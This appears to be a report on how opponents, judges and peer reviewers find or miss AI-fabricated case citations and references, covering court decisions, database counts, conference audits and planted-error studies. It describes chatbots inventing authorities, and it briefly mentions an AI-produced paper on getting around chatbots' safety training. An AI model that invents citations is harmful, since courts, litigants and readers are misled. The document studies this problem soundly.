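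Refunding the cost of a successful check makes only a small difference in the inspection game, because opponents still pay for the checks that find nothing. In the earlier invented example, a check costs $600 and 11.1% of briefs contain an error. If courts refunded the $600 whenever a check found an error, the rate would fall only to 10.1%. Fee awards would have a large effect only if they exceeded the cost of the check and opponents could collect them.

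Some courts also give the opponent an advantage in the case itself. In *Support Community v. MPH International*, a California federal court let the defendant refile its motion without the invented authorities but did not let it replace them.

### Who files false authorities

Charlotin's database leaves out decisions that mention AI only in passing, and an opponent's allegation is usually not enough for a case to be included. Its entries go back to at least April 2023, when Brazil's electoral court fined a lawyer over a filing that included a fable co-written with ChatGPT.

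By early June 2025 Charlotin had found 149 cases, 39 of them added in May. At the end of the year Bloomberg Government reported 712, about 90% of them from decisions written that year. *Database of AI hallucinations in legal filings* (2026) lists 1,545, the latest available count.

| Date | Cases in the database | Average added per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| Early June 2025 | 149 | – |
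| 29 December 2025 | 712 | 2.8 |
| 17 May 2026 | 1,455 | 5.3 |
| 4 June 2026 | 1,545 | 5.0 |

The total more than doubled between December and June, but the pace stayed at about five new cases a day, close to the five or six a day Charlotin was adding in December. Filers may have become more careful relative to how much they use AI, or Charlotin may be near the limit of what he can process. Judges may also have stopped writing about every invented case they see.

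In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), Pfefferkorn used the database to study 114 US cases in which lawyers had filed false material, with court orders dated from June 2023 to October 2025. She looked up the size of each lawyer's firm and found that 90% of the 129 firms or other offices were solo practices or had no more than 25 lawyers. She did not compare this with small firms' share of all court filings, so the figure does not show that small-firm lawyers are more careless.

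Plaintiffs' lawyers filed the false material in 64 of the cases and defendants' lawyers in 35. The other 15 were matters such as bankruptcies and probate disputes. Defence lawyers were therefore more often in a position to find the errors, although Pfefferkorn did not record whether they did.

She left out 160 US cases with self-represented filers, which is more than the number she studied. Self-represented litigants also account for most of the recorded cases in other countries. The UNSW Centre for the Future of the Legal Profession's *GenAI, Fake Law & Fallout* (2025) gathered 520 cases from ten countries and territories, 319 of them in the United States. Of the 87 Australian cases, 68 involved self-represented litigants and ten involved legal professionals. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) attributes 64% of its entries to self-represented litigants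 and 18% to lawyers. Lee warns that these shares do not show which group makes more errors, and his tracker includes disputed and suspected cases.

None of these sources gives figures on who the opposing parties were. The case names in Charlotin's list suggest that many self-represented litigants faced companies or public bodies. These opponents usually have lawyers and can look up a citation more easily than the person who filed it, but doing so may still leave them with a large bill. The UNSW researchers found that some litigants use AI to produce long, incoherent or irrelevant documents, which opponents have to read even if every citation is real.

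The UNSW researchers searched official records for any suspected or confirmed use of generative AI, whether or not it had produced a false citation. They think they found only the "tip of the iceberg", since many decisions are never published. The United States may have so many cases partly because the public can read documents filed in its federal courts, while Australian filings are often unavailable.

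Opposing lawyers also raise some problems that the parties resolve before a hearing. If a lawyer privately reports an invented case and the filer withdraws it, there may be no ruling for a researcher to find, so counts of rulings are likely to miss some of the most effective checks.

### Who finds the errors

No published count appears to separate the errors found by opponents from those found by judges or clerks. Charlotin's table lists the party that used AI, the tool, the type of error and the penalty, but not who discovered the error. Pfefferkorn groups cases identified by opposing counsel with those identified by the court. The UNSW researchers also accept suspicions raised by either.

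Well-known cases cannot show how often opposing lawyers catch fabricated authorities. Opposing lawyers found errors in *Williams* and *Montes*, and a co-defendant's lawyer found them in *Flycatcher*. But in all three cases the court awarded fees or let the lawyer apply for them. Courts seldom do either for a lawyer who found nothing, so a collection of fee awards would make opponents look more effective than they are.

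In other cases, courts have found the errors themselves. In *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC* (Lagesen, 2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals acted on its own initiative to address a brief containing fabricated authorities. In *Boersma v. Davenport* (Joyce, 2026), the respondents did not appear in the appeal, so there was no opposing brief in which anyone could have raised the problem. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which the court discovered the false authorities.

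A researcher could read the decisions in Charlotin's database and record who first raised each error. That information would be missing from some opinions, and in cases like *Williams* it would differ between errors in the same brief. The results would also omit errors that the parties dealt with privately.

### Do sanctions deter false citations?

The largest sanctions have increased since the $5,000 penalty in *Mata*. In 2025, the Oregon Court of Appeals ordered a lawyer to pay $2,000 in *Ringo*. Konnath's *Ore. Atty Sanctioned $10K For Brief With Fabricated Citations* (2026) reports that an appellate court in the state had imposed a $10,000 sanction by March 2026. In a federal case in Oregon, two lawyers faced $110,000 in fines and fees, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge hands down $110K penalty against 2 lawyers for AI errors*. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) explains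 that $15,500 of this was the lead lawyer's fine, which the judge calculated from the number of false citations and quotations. The judge also permanently dismissed the plaintiffs' claims because the evidence suggested that one of them had taken part.

Most filers face much lighter penalties than this. Of the 50 most recent decisions that Charlotin had listed in late January 2026, 20 ended with only a warning and five with an order to pay money. Nine showed no outcome. Judges were more lenient with self-represented litigants, 16 of 28 of whom received only a warning, compared with four of 21 lawyers. Some of these cases were still open, so a few filers may have received heavier penalties later.

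Sanctions may deter lawyers even though sanctions and cases have both increased, because the number of cases depends on how many people use AI to write court documents as well as on how careful they are. If lawyers file 1,000 AI-assisted briefs in one year and 10% contain an invented case, there will be 100 bad briefs. If they file 10,000 the next year and 4% contain one, there will be 400, even though lawyers have become much more careful.

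More people are also looking for these errors. If opponents and courts had found one bad brief in ten in the first year and three in ten in the second, the number of cases recorded in the database would have risen from 10 to 120, even though the error rate fell by more than half.

Sanctions also cannot affect the count immediately. Feldman filed his first false citations in June 2025, but Failla did not impose the default judgment until February 2026. Many decisions published in early 2026 must likewise concern documents filed before the heaviest sanctions. Judges may also be imposing larger penalties because they see more cases.

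Most of the filers are self-represented. They may never hear about a fine imposed on a lawyer, and professional discipline cannot deter them because they have no licence to lose. OPB's *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations* (2026) quotes Ankur Doshi, the Oregon State Bar's general counsel, as saying that people often do not know the AI is inventing cases. Courts can still make self-represented filers pay. In August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a self-represented couple to cover their opponents' fees, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026).

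Deterrence failed with some lawyers. Feldman kept filing false citations after the judge warned him, and Pfefferkorn found five lawyers involved in more than one case, including one with four in 30 days. But lawyers who checked their work because they feared a sanction would not appear in any of these records. To measure the deterrent effect, researchers would need to check random samples of filings from different years by the same method and compare the proportion that contained false authorities.

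## Court filings: errors that neither the opponent nor the judge caught

Sometimes neither the opponent nor the judge notices that a cited case is invented, and the judge relies on it. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Georgia Court of Appeals cancelled an order issued this way. According to Belanger, this appears to be the first known instance of a judge siding with someone who had seemingly relied on precedents invented by AI.

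### Shahid v. Esaam: a judge signs an order based on invented cases

Sufyan Esaam filed for divorce in April 2022 and notified his wife, Nimat Shahid, by publication, which means printing a notice instead of delivering the papers to her. The court granted the divorce in July. In October 2023 Shahid asked it to reopen the case, arguing that Esaam had not tried hard enough to find her after she moved to Texas. Esaam's lawyer, Diana Lynch, filed a response that cited seven cases, none of which appear to exist. The judge ruled for Esaam in a written order that relied on two of those cases.

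Lynch had apparently drafted that order herself. Belanger explains that overburdened judges often ask one side's lawyer to write a ruling for them to sign. A judge who only signs a draft might not look up the cases it cites, which writing the ruling would require.

Shahid told the appeal court that the two cases did not exist. Lynch ignored the point and filed a brief with 15 citations, of which seven were to fictitious cases and four to real cases irrelevant to the argument. She used one of the fictitious cases to support a request for legal fees. The court ordered Lynch to pay Shahid a $2,500 penalty, the most its rules allowed, and ordered a new hearing. The judges made no finding about who had put the invented cases into the order, and could only speculate that AI had written Lynch's brief.

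Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the original hearing, and without one an appeal court normally presumes that the trial judge followed the law. She overcame that presumption by showing that both cases in the order were fictitious. If the order had misdescribed real cases instead, the presumption would have been harder to overcome, and she might have lost.

### Torres Campos v. Munoz: an opponent repeats the fake cases

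In *Torres Campos v. Munoz* (2026), a California Court of Appeal case, Joan Pablo Torres Campos wanted shared custody of a dog, Kyra, who lived with his former partner, Leslie Munoz. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Bonar, represented her for free. In a letter to Torres's lawyer, Bonar relied on two cases about emotional well-being and stability in custody decisions. One, *Marriage of Twigg*, did not exist. It came from a blogger's article on Reddit that a friend had sent to Munoz. The other, *Marriage of Teegarden*, shared its name with a real case about financial support for a disabled husband.

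Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a declaration to the court. Torres's lawyer filed a reply but did not point out that the case was fictitious. In September 2024 the court ruled against Torres and asked his lawyer to write the formal order. The lawyer's draft cited both *Twigg* and *Teegarden*, and the court approved it.

*Citation Laundering* (Mixon, 2026) is named for the way a fake case gains credibility as it passes through genuine legal documents. Bonar herself relied on this credibility when she cited both cases again on appeal. She later explained that she had assumed somebody had already vetted them because they were in the trial court's record.

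The court dismissed Torres's appeal because he had not filed an opening brief. His side filed two motions to revive it and did not say the cases were invented until the second. Bonar replied that both were "valid, published precedents" and supplied a decision date and two more references for *Twigg*, all false. She did not admit that *Twigg* was fake until the court ordered her to produce a copy. The judges fined her $5,000.

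Torres still lost. The judges agreed that the trial court had been wrong to rely on fictitious cases, but held that he had forfeited the right to complain because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the citations. The forfeiture rule exists partly to deter gamesmanship. Without it, a lawyer who spotted a fake case could stay silent and raise it on appeal only if the client lost. The judges also recommended new rules or guidelines on verifying citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft.

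### How courts treat opponents who miss errors

Courts have also begun to criticise lawyers for failing to notice false citations, even when they did not repeat them. LawSites' *A New Wrinkle in AI Hallucination Cases* (2025) suggests that *Noland v. Land of the Free*, a California appeal from September 2025, may be the first decision to touch on whether lawyers have a duty to detect an opponent's fake citations. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2025), the appellant's lawyer had used ChatGPT to improve his briefs, and 21 of the 23 quotations in his opening brief were fabricated. The court found the fabrications itself and fined him $10,000.

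The court also found the appeal frivolous, but it refused to make him pay the other side's fees. The opposing lawyers had not reported the fabrications and had apparently learned of them from the court's order to show cause. They may also have missed a quicker victory. Barago points out that the court considered the fabrications serious enough to justify striking the brief or dismissing the appeal. But the court addressed the arguments on their merits because the opposing lawyers had done so.

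The lawyer who failed to get fees in *Jimenez-Fogarty v. Fogarty* had also filed a reply that did not mention the false citations. After the court raised the issue, opponents checked more closely. Reason's *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* reports that a defendant's lawyer later identified eight suspect citations in another filing by the same plaintiff's lawyer and described them in detail.

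A lawyer who expects to win has little reason to check the other side's citations. In *Nuvola v. Wright*, a tenant dispute in Minneapolis, the defendant's lawyer, Frederic Knaak, used AI to write a motion to send the case to arbitration, and the motion cited nonexistent cases. The plaintiff's lawyer, John Braun, did not look them up because he thought he had the winning argument. Judge Laurie Miller did deny the motion, ruling that the arbitration agreement did not cover the dispute. She found the nonexistent cases herself after the hearing, when she looked up the main authorities.

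In November 2025, Miller fined Knaak $1,000 and required him to give five presentations on the dangers of AI in legal work (Hennepin County District Court, *Order on Rule 11 Sanctions and Referral to Lawyers Professional Responsibility Board*). She wrote that the court "should not be left as the last line of defense" and that lawyers must do a basic check of the cases the other side cites. She did not sanction Braun, because he had cited no false cases himself. Under the incentive model, his decision not to check Knaak's cases made sense, because checking would have taken time without changing the result.

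Opponents also have little reason to check a point that nobody disputes. In *Dec v. Mullin*, an immigration appeal the Seventh Circuit decided in March 2026, Danuta Dec's brief cited two nonexistent cases and included an invented quotation. These errors were in the part on the standard of review, which sets how closely an appeal court examines the decision below. Both sides agreed on the standard, so the government's lawyers had little to gain from reading the authorities for it. The judges admonished Dec's lawyer, who denied using AI and thought she had copied the passage from another brief. They added that the government's failure to notice the errors "gives us pause, albeit to a lesser degree".

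When there are several opponents, each may read only part of a brief. In *Landberg v. City of New York*, the appeal in which Judge LaSalle questioned the lawyers, the court found at least three apparently fictitious cases in the plaintiff's brief and ten others that misrepresented the law, according to UIC Law Library. Neither the City's lawyer nor the landowner's lawyer had raised the errors. The City's lawyer said she had focused on the part that concerned the City.

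UIC Law Library states that lawyers have no affirmative duty to investigate everything an opponent files, although they must report serious misconduct they know about. Judges increasingly expect them to do more. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, a Texas federal court said it expected all parties to alert it to citation errors.

Thomas Wilkinson, a member of the American Bar Association's ethics committee, objects to punishing lawyers who miss invented cases in an opponent's filing. He tells ABA Journal, in *More courts are coming down on 'non-offending counsel' for AI missteps*, that it is "somewhat of a slippery slope" to sanction lawyers whose own submissions are accurate. Rule 11 makes lawyers responsible for what they file, and the association's model ethics rules forbid them to make false statements to a court, so a lawyer who overlooks an opponent's invented case has broken neither rule.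 But April Dawson, a law professor who tracks these decisions, argues that representing a client properly includes reading the cases the opponent relies on.

Wilkinson accepts that a court disappointed in such lawyers' diligence may refuse them the relief they ask for. Courts have mostly stayed within this limit so far. Braun and the government's lawyers in *Dec* received only criticism, and the lawyers in *Noland* lost a chance to recover fees. Torres lost an argument on appeal, but his lawyer had put the false cases into the order. Even without sanctions, the threat of losing fees gives lawyers a reason to check. Bloomberg Government's *Detecting AI Misconduct by Opposing Counsel Is a Lawyer's Duty* describes this as financial self-defence. A strict duty to check everything would be hardest to justify in small disputes like *Nuvola*, where an innocent client might pay more for the check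 than the point was worth.

### When there is no active opponent

Peter Henderson, the Princeton researcher who called for a free collection of case law, thinks the adversarial process usually works. He told Belanger that opponents generally flag fake cases, so courts probably overlook only a few. He saw the Georgia appeal as an example of the process working. But he expected more errors to get through in courts with heavy caseloads and less active opponents.

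Shahid needed permission to appeal, which the court granted in July 2024, according to the Georgia Court of Appeals' *Nimat Shahid v. Sufyan Esaam* (2024). She did not win until June 2025, 20 months after asking the trial court to reopen her divorce, and she won only a new hearing on that question. As Belanger notes, people exhausted by a divorce may not have the energy or money to appeal. If Shahid had given up, the order would have stood and probably nobody outside the case would have heard of it. We therefore can't infer much from successful appeals about how many other orders rely on invented cases.

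John Browning, a retired Texas appeals judge, told Belanger he thought similar mistakes were very likely, because busy trial judges rely on lawyers to draft orders in many kinds of cases.

In some proceedings, no opponent is there to object. If a defendant never responds, the court may enter a default judgment after hearing only from the plaintiff. A judge who grants an *ex parte* request, like the one in *Prince Global*, also hears from only one side. When both sides agree on an order, neither gains from finding fault with the citations because both want the judge to sign it. A self-represented opponent may want to object but lack the training or database subscription needed to check a case.

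A reply brief is normally the last one the parties file, so even an active opponent usually has no chance to answer it. In the Fifth Circuit's *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions, Incorporated* (2026), the judges listed 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements in a reply brief. One quotation was attributed to the opponent's own brief, so the opponent could easily have recognised it as false. The lawyer who filed the reply said she first learned of the errors three months later, when the court ordered her to explain them. The court fined her $2,500.

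### Estimating how many errors nobody finds

A method called capture and recapture could be used to estimate the number of errors in court filings that nobody finds. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then later catch a second batch and see what share is marked. If half the second batch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish.

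Suppose opponents find 60 errors in a set of briefs, courts independently find 50 in the same briefs, and 30 of these are the same errors. Opponents therefore found 30 of the courts' 50, or 60%. If they also found 60% of all the errors, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The general formula multiplies the two counts and divides by the overlap:

60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together, opponents and courts found 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 different errors, so they missed about 20.

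This calculation assumes that every error is equally easy to find, but opponents and courts are both more likely to notice a case that does not exist than a real one that the brief misdescribes. They therefore catch many of the same easy errors, which makes the estimated total too low. The invented numbers below produce the same 60, 50 and 30 as before, but the true total is 200.

| Type of error | True number | Opponents find | Courts find | Both find | Nobody finds |
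|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented cases | 40 | 36 | 30 | 27 | 1 |
| Misdescribed real cases | 160 | 24 | 20 | 3 | 119 |
| Total | 200 | 60 | 50 | 30 | 120 |

A researcher who saw only the totals would conclude that 20 errors had escaped, when the real number was 120. Calculating each type separately would give the right numbers, 40 invented cases (36 × 30 / 27) and 160 misdescribed ones (24 × 20 / 3). But errors also vary within each type, so an estimate from real data would probably still be too low.

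The two searches must also be independent. Courts often read the opponent's brief before they check the citations, which increases the overlap between the errors each finds and lowers the estimate. If a court instead skips the citations the opponent has already challenged, the overlap is too small and the estimate too high.

One published case comes close to having two independent searches of the same filing for errors. In *Lifetime Well LLC v. IBSPOT.COM Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, 2026), Judge Kearney's staff found eight defective citations in a motion. They began drafting an order to show cause, but waited to see whether the other side's response would also contain false citations. The response contained none, and in it the other side flagged one false quotation in the motion.

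The opinion does not make clear whether that quotation was among the court's eight. If it was, the formula gives 8 × 1 / 1 = 8 errors in total, which would mean that nobody missed any. If it was not, the overlap is zero and the formula would divide by zero. A standard correction for small samples, which adds one to each of the three numbers and subtracts one from the result, gives (9 × 2 / 1) − 1 = 17 errors. Opponents and the court would then have found nine and missed eight. One case is far too little data for a reliable estimate, and the judge warned that the motion might contain further errors.

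Published orders rarely include even this much information. Judges usually list enough errors to justify a sanction, and often don't record who found each one. The appendix to *Williams v. Honl*, for instance, covers some of the problems in the brief but "not necessarily all", as Lagesen notes. Opponents may also mention only the errors that help their argument. If nobody finds anything wrong with a brief, there is no order about it.

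To collect better data, a court could have clerks check a random sample of briefs before reading the responses, and opposing lawyers could give researchers a full list of the errors they noticed. Researchers could then compare the two lists to estimate how many errors of each type both groups missed.

### From invented cases to false quotations

The errors may be getting harder to find. In *Fletcher*, the Fifth Circuit wrote that they are now often false quotations or false statements of law attributed to real cases, which are harder to recognise than invented cases. Calvert (2026) makes the same point in *A Ceaseless Struggle*. Both rely on experience and examples rather than a count of errors over time. Any such shift may be because more filers now confirm that a case exists but do not read it.

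The reply brief in *Fletcher*, for example, cited *Lewis v. Brown & Root* as a case in which the appeal court had reversed a sanction, but the court had upheld one. An opponent would have had to read the decision to notice the error. In another California appeal, *Shayan v. Shakib*, a brief quoted a real decision as explaining when a defendant can recover legal fees, but the California Court of Appeal (2025) found that the decision did not mention fees.

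Some false quotations are especially easy to miss because they state the law correctly. The brief in *Fletcher* included an invented quotation stating that courts must give notice and a hearing before imposing sanctions. Lawyers on both sides would accept that principle, so an opponent would have little reason to look up the source.

Misdescribed cases may go unpunished even when someone notices them. In *Jimenez-Fogarty*, the judge counted only citations that the lawyer's AI tool had made up entirely. According to Reason, the judge called real cases on the right topic whose holdings were completely mischaracterised "grossly misleading" citations and thought they might deserve sanctions, but he left them out of his count.

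A filer also has more possible excuses for a false quotation. The lawyer in *Fletcher* said she had relied on publicly available versions of the cases and blamed inaccurate summaries. The judges checked the summaries on three free legal websites and found none of the false quotations. She did not admit using AI until they asked her directly.

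## Peer review: what reviewers find in papers and what they miss

A peer reviewer who misses a false citation loses nothing, whereas an opposing lawyer who misses one may lose the case. Authors submit a manuscript to a journal or conference, and an editor sends it to two to five researchers who work on similar subjects. These reviewers write reports, usually anonymously, and recommend acceptance or rejection. The authors reply, and sometimes add an experiment or correct a mistake. An editor, or an area chair at a large conference, then decides. Journals may ask for several rounds of revision, but conferences work to a fixed date and usually allow only one reply.

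### Why reviewers check, and what they skip

The 18,054 reviewers for ICLR's 2026 meeting wrote just over four reviews each. Reviewers are unpaid, and because they are anonymous, few people learn when one finds a serious error. Nobody traces a published error back to the reviewer who overlooked it.

Conferences do punish reviewers for other things. Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) note in *HalluCitation Matters* that late reviewers for ACL's conferences may have their own submissions rejected, which encourages them to finish quickly rather than read carefully. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) report in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that ICML, a large machine-learning conference, rejected 497 papers in 2026 because their designated reviewers had broken its rules on using AI.

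Many conference reviewers have also submitted papers, so they may be competing with the authors they review. This rivalry probably makes their reviews harsher but not more thorough. Like Avianca's lawyers in *Mata*, a rival has a motive to find fault. But a reviewer who wants a paper rejected can give it a low score and say the idea isn't new enough, which takes much less time than looking up 40 references.

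Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 94 researchers in *GHOSTCITE*, 30 of whom answered questions about their work as reviewers. Of these reviewers, 23 did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. Among all respondents, 91% said authors were mainly responsible for the accuracy of citations, and only 3% said reviewers were. The sample is small, but it suggests that reviewers miss fabricated references mostly because they don't look for them.

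### Audits of references in accepted papers

In July 2026 Russinovich and colleagues published an audit of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, a computer security conference. Their program, RefChecker, looks up each reference in several databases and searches the web for any it can't find. It flags only nonexistent works and badly wrong author lists, not wrong years, small differences in names or preprints that have since been published elsewhere.

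Usually fewer than 1% of references failed this test, but the share of papers affected was higher because papers cite dozens of works. A few papers had five or more fabricated references, and some affected papers had won awards.

Sakai and colleagues examined all 17,842 papers published at three leading language-technology conferences (ACL, NAACL and EMNLP) and their workshops in 2024 and 2025. They extracted about 740,000 references and selected those that mentioned an ACL conference or the preprint server arXiv. They compared the titles with four databases, which left 4,104 without a close match. Checking these by hand, they found 295 papers with at least one fabricated reference, 20 from 2024 and 275 from 2025. More than half of the 295 were from EMNLP 2025, the last of the six meetings.

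Most unmatched references were false alarms. When a paper had only one, it was fabricated about 5% of the time, but every paper with nine or more had at least one fabricated reference. Sakai and colleagues gave authors the benefit of the doubt and ignored references to most other publishers, so the true number of affected papers is probably higher.

GPTZero, a company that sells tools for detecting AI text and fabricated references, scanned 4,841 papers that NeurIPS accepted in 2025. *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers* (Shmatko, Adam and colleagues) lists 100 fabrications that a person at the company confirmed. It gives the number of affected papers as 51 in one place and 53 in another.

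Some of the fabricated references should have been easy to catch. One listed its authors as "John Smith and Jane Doe", and another began "Firstname Lastname". *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* classifies 66 of the 100 references on GPTZero's list as complete inventions, which a reviewer could have exposed by searching for their titles. NeurIPS had told its reviewers that year to flag fabricated references.

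GPTZero benefits from finding a large problem, but an independent check supports its results. In *Is This the Real Life?*, Stringhini and Blackburn ran their own free program on 50 of the papers and checked the flagged references by hand. Authors had already corrected 26 of the 100 references GPTZero had listed. Of the other 74, the program flagged 71 and misread three. It also found 36 fabrications that GPTZero had not listed.

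The capture-recapture formula described earlier gives about 74 × 107 / 71 = 112 fabrications in these papers, only two more than the programs found between them. That estimate is probably too low because both programs rely on similar databases. It also doesn't cover papers in which GPTZero found no fabrications.

Three other audits cover more years or other fields. Xu and colleagues checked 2.2 million references in papers from eight AI and security conferences. Their software flagged 2,530, and 16 people spent about a month confirming that 739 were invalid. The rate of invalid references in 2025 was 81% above the average for 2020 to 2024. Some of the invalid references must be ordinary human mistakes, because the earlier average was more than half the 2025 rate even though ChatGPT was unavailable or had only just appeared in three of those five years.

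*Testing Our Foundations* (Denny, Barbre and colleagues, 2026) studied research on computing education. At the field's main conference, fabricated references rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. The study also examined 828 references whose authors did not match the publisher's records. In 229 of these, the printed paper was right and the publisher's records were wrong.

Tay, of the Singapore Management University library, describes a letter in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues, who screened about 2.5 million biomedical papers and found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of them. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers*, the automated check had a precision of 91%. One paper in 2,828 had at least one fabricated reference in 2023, and one in 277 did in the first weeks of 2026. The researchers checked only references with a PubMed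 identifier, so they would have missed any fabricated reference without one.

| Papers checked | What counts as an affected paper | Share affected |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS and USENIX Security, 2025 (RefChecker) | Two or more works that do not exist or have badly wrong authors | About 5% |
| ACL, NAACL and EMNLP, 2025 | One or more fabricated references to an ACL or arXiv paper | 2.6% |
| NeurIPS, 2025 (GPTZero) | One or more fabrications confirmed by a person | 1.1% |
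| Eight AI and security conferences, 2020–2025 | One or more untraceable or severely wrong references | 1.1% |
| Main computing education conference, 2026 | One or more references with provably false details | 2.3% |
| Biomedical papers, 2025 | One or more references found in no database | 0.2% |

Fabricated references appear to be rarer in medicine than in computer science, although the methods differ too much for a close comparison. Journals can miss obvious cases too. Retraction Watch reports that a librarian became suspicious of an article in the Springer Nature journal *Digestive Diseases and Sciences* and found that 12 of its 14 references did not exist. The author said the list was a mistake and sent a replacement, which also contained nonexistent sources.

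### Does a fabricated reference invalidate a paper?

In response to the GPTZero scan, the NeurIPS board said that even if 1.1% of papers had incorrect references because of AI, "the content of the papers themselves are not necessarily invalidated" (Goldman, 2026, *NeurIPS, one of the world's top academic AI conferences, accepted research papers*). An author might, for example, have described a real paper to a chatbot, asked it to format the reference and received the wrong details.

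This explanation fits the 27 of the 100 references that *Compound Deception* found to mix real and false details, such as a real title with invented authors. It fits the 66 complete inventions less well, since they don't seem to be based on any real paper. Stringhini and Blackburn argue that if authors cannot be trusted to cite papers that exist, readers have no reason to trust the rest of their work. They add that correcting the reference is not enough, because the sentence it was supposed to support may also be an AI invention.

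A sarcastic blog post, *machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), criticises the board's reply and raises the question of what a single fabricated reference implies about the rest of a paper. Goldman reports GPTZero's view that about half of the affected papers were probably written by AI or with a lot of help from it. But most contained only one or two fabrications. To settle the question, researchers would have to compare the results of papers with and without fabricated references, for example by rerunning their experiments.

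### How often do reviewers catch fabricated references?

Audits of accepted papers show only what reviewers missed, so a detection rate also requires data on papers before review.

Stringhini and Blackburn used their software to check submissions to two conferences they chaired, and found fabricated references in eight of 408 submissions to one (ACSAC 2025) and 11 of about 300 to the other (ICWSM 2026). One reference was so plausible that its supposed author, another of the chairs, had to check their own publications to confirm they hadn't written it. USENIX Security rejected 21 of 1,181 submissions for fabricated references. But the chairs used software to find these cases, so the figures don't show what reviewers would have noticed.

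GPTZero also scanned 300 ICLR submissions, each already assessed by three to five reviewers. Esau, Shmatko and colleagues report in *GPTZero finds over 50 new hallucinations in ICLR 2026 submissions* that 50 of them contained at least one fabrication and that most reviewers had missed the fabrications. They do not say exactly how many reviewers noticed. The 300 papers may also be unrepresentative. If the same share, 17%, of all 19,525 submissions had contained a fabrication, that would be more than 3,000 papers, but ICLR rejected only 779 without a full decision, for all reasons combined. Authors withdrew another 5,042, some of which may also have contained fabrications.

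Sakai and colleagues compared accepted papers with anonymous preprints that authors had agreed to make public during review. Papers with four or more unmatched references are the most informative, because about three-quarters contained a fabrication. They made up 1.3% of the preprints from the two largest review rounds of 2025, and at most 0.7% of the papers accepted that year. So perhaps half of the worst cases disappeared before publication, though reviewers may have rejected these papers for other reasons, or the authors may have corrected them. The comparison is also imperfect, because fewer than one in five submissions were public and the accepted papers include workshop papers that went through a different process.

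The closest available figure to a detection rate comes from biology. In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) followed 2,241 papers with unmatched references from the preprint server bioRxiv to their published versions. They estimate that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained, so reviewers, editors and authors together removed only about 15%. Reviewers were probably responsible for only some of these removals, since journal staff often check references and authors sometimes correct their own mistakes. On the other hand, the sample leaves out papers that were rejected after a reviewer noticed a fabrication, unless another journal later published them.

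Zhao and colleagues also examined 30,981 manuscripts rejected by arXiv, where moderators screen papers briefly but do not review them. By August 2025, 2.2% of references in rejected manuscripts were fabricated, about 4.5 times the rate in accepted papers. An estimated 78.8% of fabricated references still got through, because most were spread thinly across many papers that otherwise looked normal.

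### Planted errors: what reviewers miss when they read closely

Most reviewers don't check references, so references are a poor test of their ability. Studies that plant errors in papers test what reviewers do judge, which is the methods and conclusions. The best-known of these studies tested reviewers for the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), long before AI could write a paper.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) took a paper that a journal was about to publish, inserted eight weaknesses in its design, analysis or interpretation, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied mentioned two of the eight on average. Only 10% found four or more, and 16% found none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers, or asking reviewers to sign their reports, made no difference to how many weaknesses they found.

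Schroter and colleagues (2008) tested whether training would help reviewers find errors. They sent 607 BMJ reviewers three papers in turn, each paper containing nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Some then attended a training session, some studied a self-taught package and the rest received no training. The average was 2.71 for the second paper and 3.0 for the third. In an earlier report on the same trial, trained reviewers found more errors than untrained ones soon after training, about three compared with two, but the advantage had gone six months later.

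The flaw reviewers detected most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who recommended rejection mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of the others. Finding a serious error may have led reviewers to recommend rejection, or those who had already decided to recommend it may have listed more reasons.

Editors normally get several reviews of each paper. If three reviewers each had an independent 29% chance of finding each error, together they would find about 64% of the errors (1 − 0.71³). But reviewers tend to find the same obvious errors. As an invented example, suppose a paper has three obvious errors and six subtle ones, and each reviewer has a 60% chance of finding each obvious error and a 13% chance of finding each subtle one. Each reviewer still finds 29% of the errors on average, but the three together find only 54%, including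 94% of the obvious errors and 34% of the subtle ones.

These results may not apply exactly to AI-generated work, because the studies are old, concerned medical trials, and used errors that people chose. AI can also make mistakes that a human author would be unlikely to make, such as describing an experiment that never took place. A reviewer who sees only the manuscript may be unable to detect this.

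### AI-generated papers sent to human reviewers

In 2025 the Tokyo company Sakana AI tested whether reviewers would accept papers by its AI Scientist-v2, a system that proposes an idea, runs the experiments and writes up the results (Yamada et al., *The AI Scientist-v2*, 2025). With the organisers' agreement, Sakana submitted three papers to an ICLR workshop. Reviewers knew that some submissions might be AI-generated, but not which ones.

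One paper received scores of 6, 7 and 6, high enough for acceptance, while the other two scored too low. The successful paper reported that a technique for helping neural networks combine what they had learned did not work as hoped. Sakana withdrew it before publication, as planned.

Sakana's own researchers then found faults in the papers. One, for example, credited a type of neural network invented in 1997 to a textbook from 2016. The researchers concluded that none of the three met the standard of ICLR's main conference, which accepts a much smaller share of submissions than its workshops. The company had also picked the three papers from a larger set, so the result shows only that the system could sometimes produce an acceptable workshop paper.

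Later in 2025 another company, Intology, announced that ACL's main conference had accepted a paper produced by its system, Zochi, about getting around chatbots' safety training. Intology's staff had made the figures and some small corrections.

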